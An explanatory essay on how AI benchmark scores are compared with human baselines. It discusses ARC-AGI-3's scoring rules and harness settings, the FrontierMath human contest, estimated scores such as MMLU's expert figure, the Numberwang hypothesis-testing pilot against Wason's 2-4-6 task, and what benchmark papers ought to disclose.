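The second change raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%. A player who is far ahead of the baseline on five of six levels but needs twice the baseline number of actions on the third level would score 89% under the old cap. Under the new one, the same player would score 100%, because extra credit from the other levels makes up for the slow one. A player reaches the new cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and saving more actions than that earns no further credit.

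ARC Prize puts the combined effect of the two changes at about half a percentage point. The published scores of the four models tested at launch moved by no more than a quarter of a point, partly because the models completed so few levels and partly because the new baseline is close to the old one on hard levels. If only two or three people complete a level, the upper median is still the second-best result. That is true of the final level in five of the 25 public games, and in eight more the baseline moved only from second place to third.

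The new baseline is therefore less typical than the word "median" suggests, because it is the median of only those players who completed the level. A median of all players would not exist for levels that most people fail to complete.

### What the critics objected to

The clearest objection to the launch results was that they compared two different measures. According to the technical paper's abstract, people can solve 100% of the games, while AI systems score below 1%. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, whereas the AI scores measure how efficiently a model played. The Decoder warned readers that "machines and humans aren't measured on the same scale".

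The public results allow a rough estimate of how ordinary players would score under the models' rule. Exactly ten people played each of five public games, and ARC Prize lists how far each player got. If every level they completed had earned full marks, their average score would be 67%. The true average must be lower, because many of those levels took more actions than the baseline. These five games were also easier than most, with 56% of players solving them.

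An average player would therefore score well below 100%, so the critics were right that the comparison was misleading. That player would still score far above the models of March 2026, which supports ARC Prize's claim that people were far ahead.

Critics also objected to the squaring, which turns a moderate difference in efficiency into a large difference in score. According to the technical paper, a rule without squaring would give half marks to a player who used twice as many actions as a person, and so would not separate near-human play from much worse play. Squaring is reasonable for a benchmark about learning efficiently, but it makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. A score of 63% could belong to a model that completes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or to one that earns full marks in 63% of the games and none in the rest.

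The longest dispute concerned the harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use. At launch, ARC Prize tested every model with the same brief prompt and no special harness. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued that ordinary people manage without hand-crafted help, so a generally intelligent system should too. ARC Prize also had evidence that a harness can help with one game but not another. With a harness that researchers had designed around three other games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another. Without it, the model scored 0% on both.

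That is a good argument against software containing strategies for these games, but a weaker one against letting a model keep its memory. People in the test centre remembered their reasoning from the previous move. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could retain its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Neither setting contains information about the games.

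### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now publishes results with two kinds of harness. The standard harness is the same for all models, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

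The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. She also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol, the older model, used the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement, but a smaller one than the popular comparison suggests.

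By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

The adapter results are more relevant for a comparison with people, who keep their memory from one move to the next. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the adapter run, because a model that efficient would have scored far more than the 62.7% GPT-6 Astra got with the standard harness. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a harder standard than the median of all participants.

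The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. Even on that harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, while the public players could have scored at most 67% on five fairly easy games. The model's score comes from harder games. An average participant would almost certainly have scored lower than the model.

### Eight teams of mathematicians

The choice between an average and a panel score can also decide whether humans or models score higher. In March 2025 Epoch AI held a contest at MIT to get a human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 mathematics questions from undergraduate to research level. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 people took part in eight teams of four or five. They were exceptional undergraduates and specialists, such as people with a PhD in mathematics. Epoch had told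 applicants that it might not be able to accept everyone.

The teams had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. They could search the web and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team for help. The top three teams received $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants got $150.

OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the questions, which beat the average team's 19%. But it lost to the eight teams combined, who scored 35% when a question counted as solved if at least one team solved it. Neither comparison is strong evidence about AI at the end of 2026, but the contest is still a clear example of how the scoring rule can change a conclusion.

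The model solved five questions and the average team solved 4.4, which Epoch reasonably treats as roughly equal. The teams' combined score of eight gives them a clearer lead, but they had eight chances at each question while the model had one. A fairer test would have compared the combined score with the number of questions that o4-mini solved at least once in eight runs.

Even the average score came from teams, whose members could divide up the questions and correct one another. A mathematician working alone would probably have solved fewer, but nobody measured how many.

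The teams also tended to solve the same questions. If each team had had an independent 19% chance on every question, at least one of the eight teams would have solved about 81% of them, but the actual figure was 35%. The teams gave about 35 correct answers in total, all to the same eight of the 23 questions, and on average more than half the teams solved each of those eight. Adding more teams of the same kind would probably have raised the combined score only slightly. The five questions that the model solved were all among the eight that the teams solved.

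Several features of the contest may have lowered the human score. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Teams had an average of less than 12 minutes per question, whereas people who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite question. The points system may also have lowered the score, because it gave teams that wanted to win good reason to spend time on questions they were less likely to solve. An advanced question earned two points and a general question earned one, and teams got an extra point for each subject in which they answered a question correctly.

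Epoch also chose questions that required less background knowledge or suited the participants' expertise, because it wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. This helped the teams, but 70% of the contest questions were at research level, compared with 40% of the full benchmark, which worked against them.

To estimate a human score for all 300 questions, Epoch reweighted the results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty levels. The average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, but the model scored only 19% when Epoch tested it on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human scores may also be far too high. Epoch suspects that the contest's lower-difficulty questions were easier than other benchmark questions at the same difficulty level. A random sample of questions would have removed the need for an adjustment,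 but the teams would have faced many more questions in fields that none of them had studied.

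## Benchmarks with no human score, or a borrowed one

Epoch AI had a rough human score from the FrontierMath contest to adjust, but many benchmarks have no human results at all. Kang and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Fifty-two included no human evaluation, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. At most 21, about a fifth, gave both a score and a sample size.

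Only one paper stated a time limit for its human solvers, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. Forty of the 47 human accuracies in these papers are above 70%, and researchers often use such scores to justify a new benchmark. Kang and colleagues point out that researchers who left out details may still have run their studies well. All 101 benchmarks come from one software toolkit for testing vision models, so the proportions may be quite different for mathematics, coding or agent benchmarks.

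### Estimated and borrowed scores

The best-known estimated score belongs to MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They tested crowd workers, who got 34.5% right, and estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without testing any experts. The estimate used 95th-percentile human scores on the real exams that supplied some of the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. For subjects without such data, they made an educated guess.

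The estimate of 89.8% for experts on MMLU describes an imaginary team that sends a different top candidate to each exam, so it can be right even if nobody has ever scored that high. It is a sensible rough target for a benchmark on which the best model of 2020 got less than half the questions right, but it is far too rough for comparing scores that are close. In December 2023 Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra, with 90.0%, was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, a lead of 0.2 points. If the guesses in the estimate covered half of the questions and were 2 points too low, the expert figure would rise to 90.8%, above Gemini Ultra's score.

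A score borrowed from an earlier experiment at least comes from people who did a similar task. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, rebuilt ten behavioural experiments as web pages, including tests of memory and of spotting phishing emails, and had AI agents complete them in a browser. They calculated the human averages and spreads from data that the original experimenters had released, where such data existed. On each measure of performance, an agent's score is

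Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where x is the agent's result, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original participants, and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. An agent that matches the average participant scores 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation better scores 0.84.

Borrowing human data saves the cost of recruiting, and data collected before chatbots existed cannot contain their answers. But the formula works only if people would get the same mean and spread on the new version of the task. Fernandez and colleagues adapted every experiment to their own platform and kept the original stimuli only where the licence allowed it.

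Suppose the original participants averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An agent that gets 85% on the new version then receives a score of 0.84. If the new stimuli are easier and people would average 80% on them, the agent should receive only 0.69. If people would average 85%, the agent is just average. Testing even a few dozen people on the new pages would reveal a difference that large.

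Two of the ten experiments have no accuracy score. In one, participants decide whom a self-driving car should save, and in the other they are offered gambles. Fernandez and colleagues reason that no direction of preference is better than another, so it makes no sense to reward an agent for being more extreme than people. For these tasks they test only whether the agent's choices show the same patterns as people's.

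### Questions that look easy

Researchers can also skip the human test because they judge that people would find the questions easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, contains 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It is meant to test how consistently models answer questions that most people can manage.

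Kelly and colleagues required each starting question to test a single ability, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that a model's failure would look absurd, and that the question was "easily human-solvable without domain expertise". None of these requirements involved giving the question to people who had not seen it before, and the paper's abstract gives no human score. Kelly and colleagues set out to compare model errors with "human difficulty", but their rules for choosing questions establish only that reviewers expected people to succeed.

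Such expectations are often a little too high. People scored below the 90% that SimpleBench's creator had predicted, and they missed about 7% of the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, even though reviewers had unanimously approved every question.

The five best models on Humanity's First Exam got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, so a few points matter more than they would if models scored 50%. On a stricter measure, which requires success across repeated attempts and four closely related versions of a question, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. The paper describes these as tasks "where perfect consistency is expected", but people make mistakes too. Someone who gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all four versions right only 89% of the time, even with one attempt at each. It is therefore unclear whether the best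 model is already more consistent than a typical person.

The main finding does not depend on this. All 18 models got more questions right at least once than they got right every time, with gaps of 8 to 80 points. That is a useful warning to anyone who wants to automate a task, however consistent people are at it.

### The Numberwang pilot

A pilot experiment from January 2025 shows how a missing human score can limit what researchers learn. The AI safety researcher eggsyntax and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can form and test hypotheses, as scientists do. Their forum post *Numberwang* describes how 11 models tried to discover hidden rules about lists of whole numbers.

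The researchers wrote 60 rules and picked ten of varying difficulty. The easiest required the numbers to be in increasing order. A harder one required the list to contain an odd number of odd numbers. For each rule, a model saw three lists that obeyed it. The model then proposed five lists of its own, was told which obeyed the rule, and could repeat this for up to 19 rounds before giving a final answer. Another AI model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, checked the lists and judged whether the answer was equivalent to the real rule.

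On average, the models found 11% of the rules. Four models found none, five found one, OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. In about a quarter of cases the model did not give its answer in the required format, so some of the failures were not due to reasoning.

In one case, o1-preview failed to find the rule that the number of items in a list must be prime. After four rounds, it answered that any list of at least two whole numbers satisfied the rule. It had tested lists of zero, one, two and three numbers, but not four, which would have disproved its answer. It still had 15 rounds left.

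Because the post has no human baseline, it doesn't show whether a person would have tried a list of four. A reader encouraged the researchers to give people the same test, because it "matters a lot for what the takeaways should be". The author agreed and promised to aim for a human baseline, but said it might be out of scope for a project with limited resources.

That was a fair reason for a volunteer project, although paying solvers need not have cost much. Thirty people spending ten minutes on each of the ten rules would have worked 50 hours in total, which costs $600 at $12 an hour. The researchers would also have needed time to build a website for the solvers, recruit them and check their answers.

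Several readers offered to take the test or suggested recruiting from online forums. These volunteers would have been keen solvers, who raise the score in a volunteer study. They could also have read the answers, because the post lists all ten rules and links to the other 50, so testing them would have required new rules.

The researchers played four rounds against each other, using different rules, and found the answer every time, in two to 11 turns. They say nobody should treat this as an official baseline. Four successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate as low as 51%, and people who have just designed a guessing game are probably better at it than most.

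### Why Wason's students cannot fill the gap

The post cites one published human result as a partial comparison, in which only about 20% of people solved a similar problem. The result comes from an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. They had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers and learning whether each set obeyed it. The rule was that the numbers increase.

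The two tests differed in almost every respect, so a comparison with this 20% does not show that Claude 3.6 Sonnet, at 40%, is twice as good as people, or that the 11% average is about half as good.

| | Students in 1960 | Models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules to find | One | Ten, including the students' rule as the easiest |
| Starting examples | One, chosen to suggest a wrong rule | Three for each rule, with no intention to mislead |
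| Tests allowed | No fixed number, in 45 minutes | Up to 95 lists |
| Advice | Use as few sets of numbers as possible | Consider six hypotheses and try to disprove them |
| After a wrong answer | Carry on | Stop |

The post mentions both the misleading example and the single rule. The example matters a great deal because Wason designed the task so that people who looked only for confirmation would almost certainly go wrong. Someone who thinks the rule is "go up in twos" can test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" each time, and never discover the mistake. That makes the experiment a good demonstration of a common reasoning error but a poor measure of how often people can find a hidden rule.

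The 20% also counts only the students whose first answer was right, who were six of 29, or 21%. With so few students, the 95% interval runs from 10% to 38%. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29, or 72%, eventually found the rule. The models in the pilot had only one final answer, so the 21% is closer to how the pilot scored them. But the students knew that they could try again after a mistake. Those whose first answer was wrong had tested fewer than four sets of numbers on average, while those who were right first time had tested eight.

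Advice in the instructions can also change the results. Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models an adapted version of the task with many different rules. The six models that reason at length before answering found the rule in 42% of games on average. That average rose to 56% when the instructions told them to consider opposites or alternatives, methods psychologists had developed for people. The pilot's instructions warned models about confirmation bias, but Wason's students had no such help.

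In the same research, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in 73% of games, close to the 72% of students who eventually found Wason's. But the model faced many rules instead of one, had 45 turns, and succeeded if any of its guesses along the way was right. The two figures therefore don't show that AI has reached human level at discovering rules, since there is no evidence that people would get 72% on the model's version.

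A fair comparison needs people and models to attempt the same task. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), people and models explored a simulated world to find out which objects cause an effect and by what rule. They faced the same two types of rule, with 51 people per type in each human condition and 24 attempts per type for each model. If people and a model each succeeded about half the time, the 95% interval for the gap between them on one type of rule would be about ±24 points, so the study can detect only large differences.

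The *Numberwang* researchers later tested models in invented worlds with random scientific laws. AI Safety Camp, which hosted the project, says in its summary that leading models can generate and test hypotheses in these worlds, "although not yet reliably". The summary gives no human results, and the titles of eggsyntax's later posts do not suggest any, so readers still do not know whether people can do such tasks reliably.

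### Claims that do not need people

Researchers can learn a good deal from a benchmark without testing anyone, as long as they limit what they claim.

| Claim | Human score needed? |
|---|---|
| One model does better than another on these items | No |
| Models have improved on these items | No |
| A model fails on a particular item | No, if the answer key is right |
| People can solve the items | Yes, but a few solvers may be enough |
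| A model matches, exceeds or trails people | Yes, from a stated group under comparable conditions |

Claims that don't depend on a human score, such as rankings of models, still need enough data. In the pilot, Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four rules and o1-preview found three, but Sonnet found only three in each of two reruns, so the pilot doesn't show which model is better. The researchers had also refined their instructions mainly by trying them on Sonnet, which may have helped it. The improvement from 42% to 56% in the later study is better evidence, because the same models played the same games with different instructions.

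Some words imply a human standard without stating it. The *Numberwang* post says that most models did "very badly", which is true compared with finding all ten rules. Whether it is true compared with people depends on how many rules people would find. If an average person would find one, the average model did about as well, but if they would find eight, the models were far behind.

Even a benchmark of trivial questions is worth testing on people. A single trivial question, such as counting four mugs, often needs no study, but a benchmark has hundreds of questions, and some will have unclear wording, details too small to see or a wrong answer key. A few people who have not seen the questions can find many of these faults in an afternoon. That may be all the testing the benchmark needs if the best model scores 50%. But if the best model scores 97%, as on Humanity's First Exam, only a careful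 measurement can show whether people score higher than the model.

A human test also seems unnecessary when a model solves a problem that no person had solved. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many capable people have tried for decades to solve such problems without success, and that record is a far more demanding baseline than any paid panel of solvers. It is enough to support the claim that a system, or people working with one, has done something new.

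That claim covers only the problem in question. It does not give the model's success rate, because people hear much more about the open problems models solve than the ones they try and fail to solve. It also does not show how the model compares with a typical mathematician on a typical problem, or with anyone on a different kind of task. Kelly and colleagues mention these mathematical successes because the same models still make mistakes on elementary questions.

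### Equal scores, different reasoning

Even a well-measured human score supports claims only about results. Beger, Yi and colleagues examined more than results in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, each built around a simple idea such as inside and outside. They asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, then judged whether the rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended.

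When given the grids as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules often relied on superficial shortcuts and captured the intended idea much less often than people's rules did. When given images, the models were far less accurate, but many of their rules were still right, and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the ideas with text and understated it with images.

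A shortcut can produce a correct answer. Suppose a puzzle's rule is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape is blue in every example and in the test grid. "Keep the blue shape" then gives the same answer. Suppose also that people and a model each solve 75 of 100 such puzzles, but people use the intended rule for 70 of their correct answers and the model for only 50. If someone recoloured the shapes so that every shortcut failed, people would solve 70 and the model 50, a 20-point gap that was not visible in the original scores.

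The rule that a person or model writes down may not be the one they used. Comparing which questions people and models get wrong avoids this problem. Kang and colleagues did this for visual questions, using a measure on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The closest match between a model and a group of people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the rest of the group. Similar accuracy scores would not have revealed this difference.

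### What to disclose

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) listed 46 good practices for AI benchmarks in *BetterBench* and checked 24 benchmarks against them. The practices include reporting how well people do and what score random answers would get. The random score costs almost nothing, so even a project that can't pay human solvers can report it. Fernandez and colleagues report one for CogArena, which lets readers see how much of its score an agent could have earned by pressing buttons at random.

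Developers who follow the STREAM standard explain a missing human baseline by saying that one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Readers should not expect a baseline later if one would be inappropriate, as with a moral preference that has no right answer, but someone else could still make the comparison with people if it was only too expensive.

Researchers should state the origin of an estimated or borrowed score wherever they report it, including in the results table. For MMLU, the label "89.8%, estimated from exam percentiles" would have helped readers in 2023 see that a lead of 0.2 points meant very little. If the score is borrowed, researchers should also list what they changed about the task and whether each change probably made it easier or harder. The *Numberwang* post did some of this in a few sentences when it cited Wason's result.
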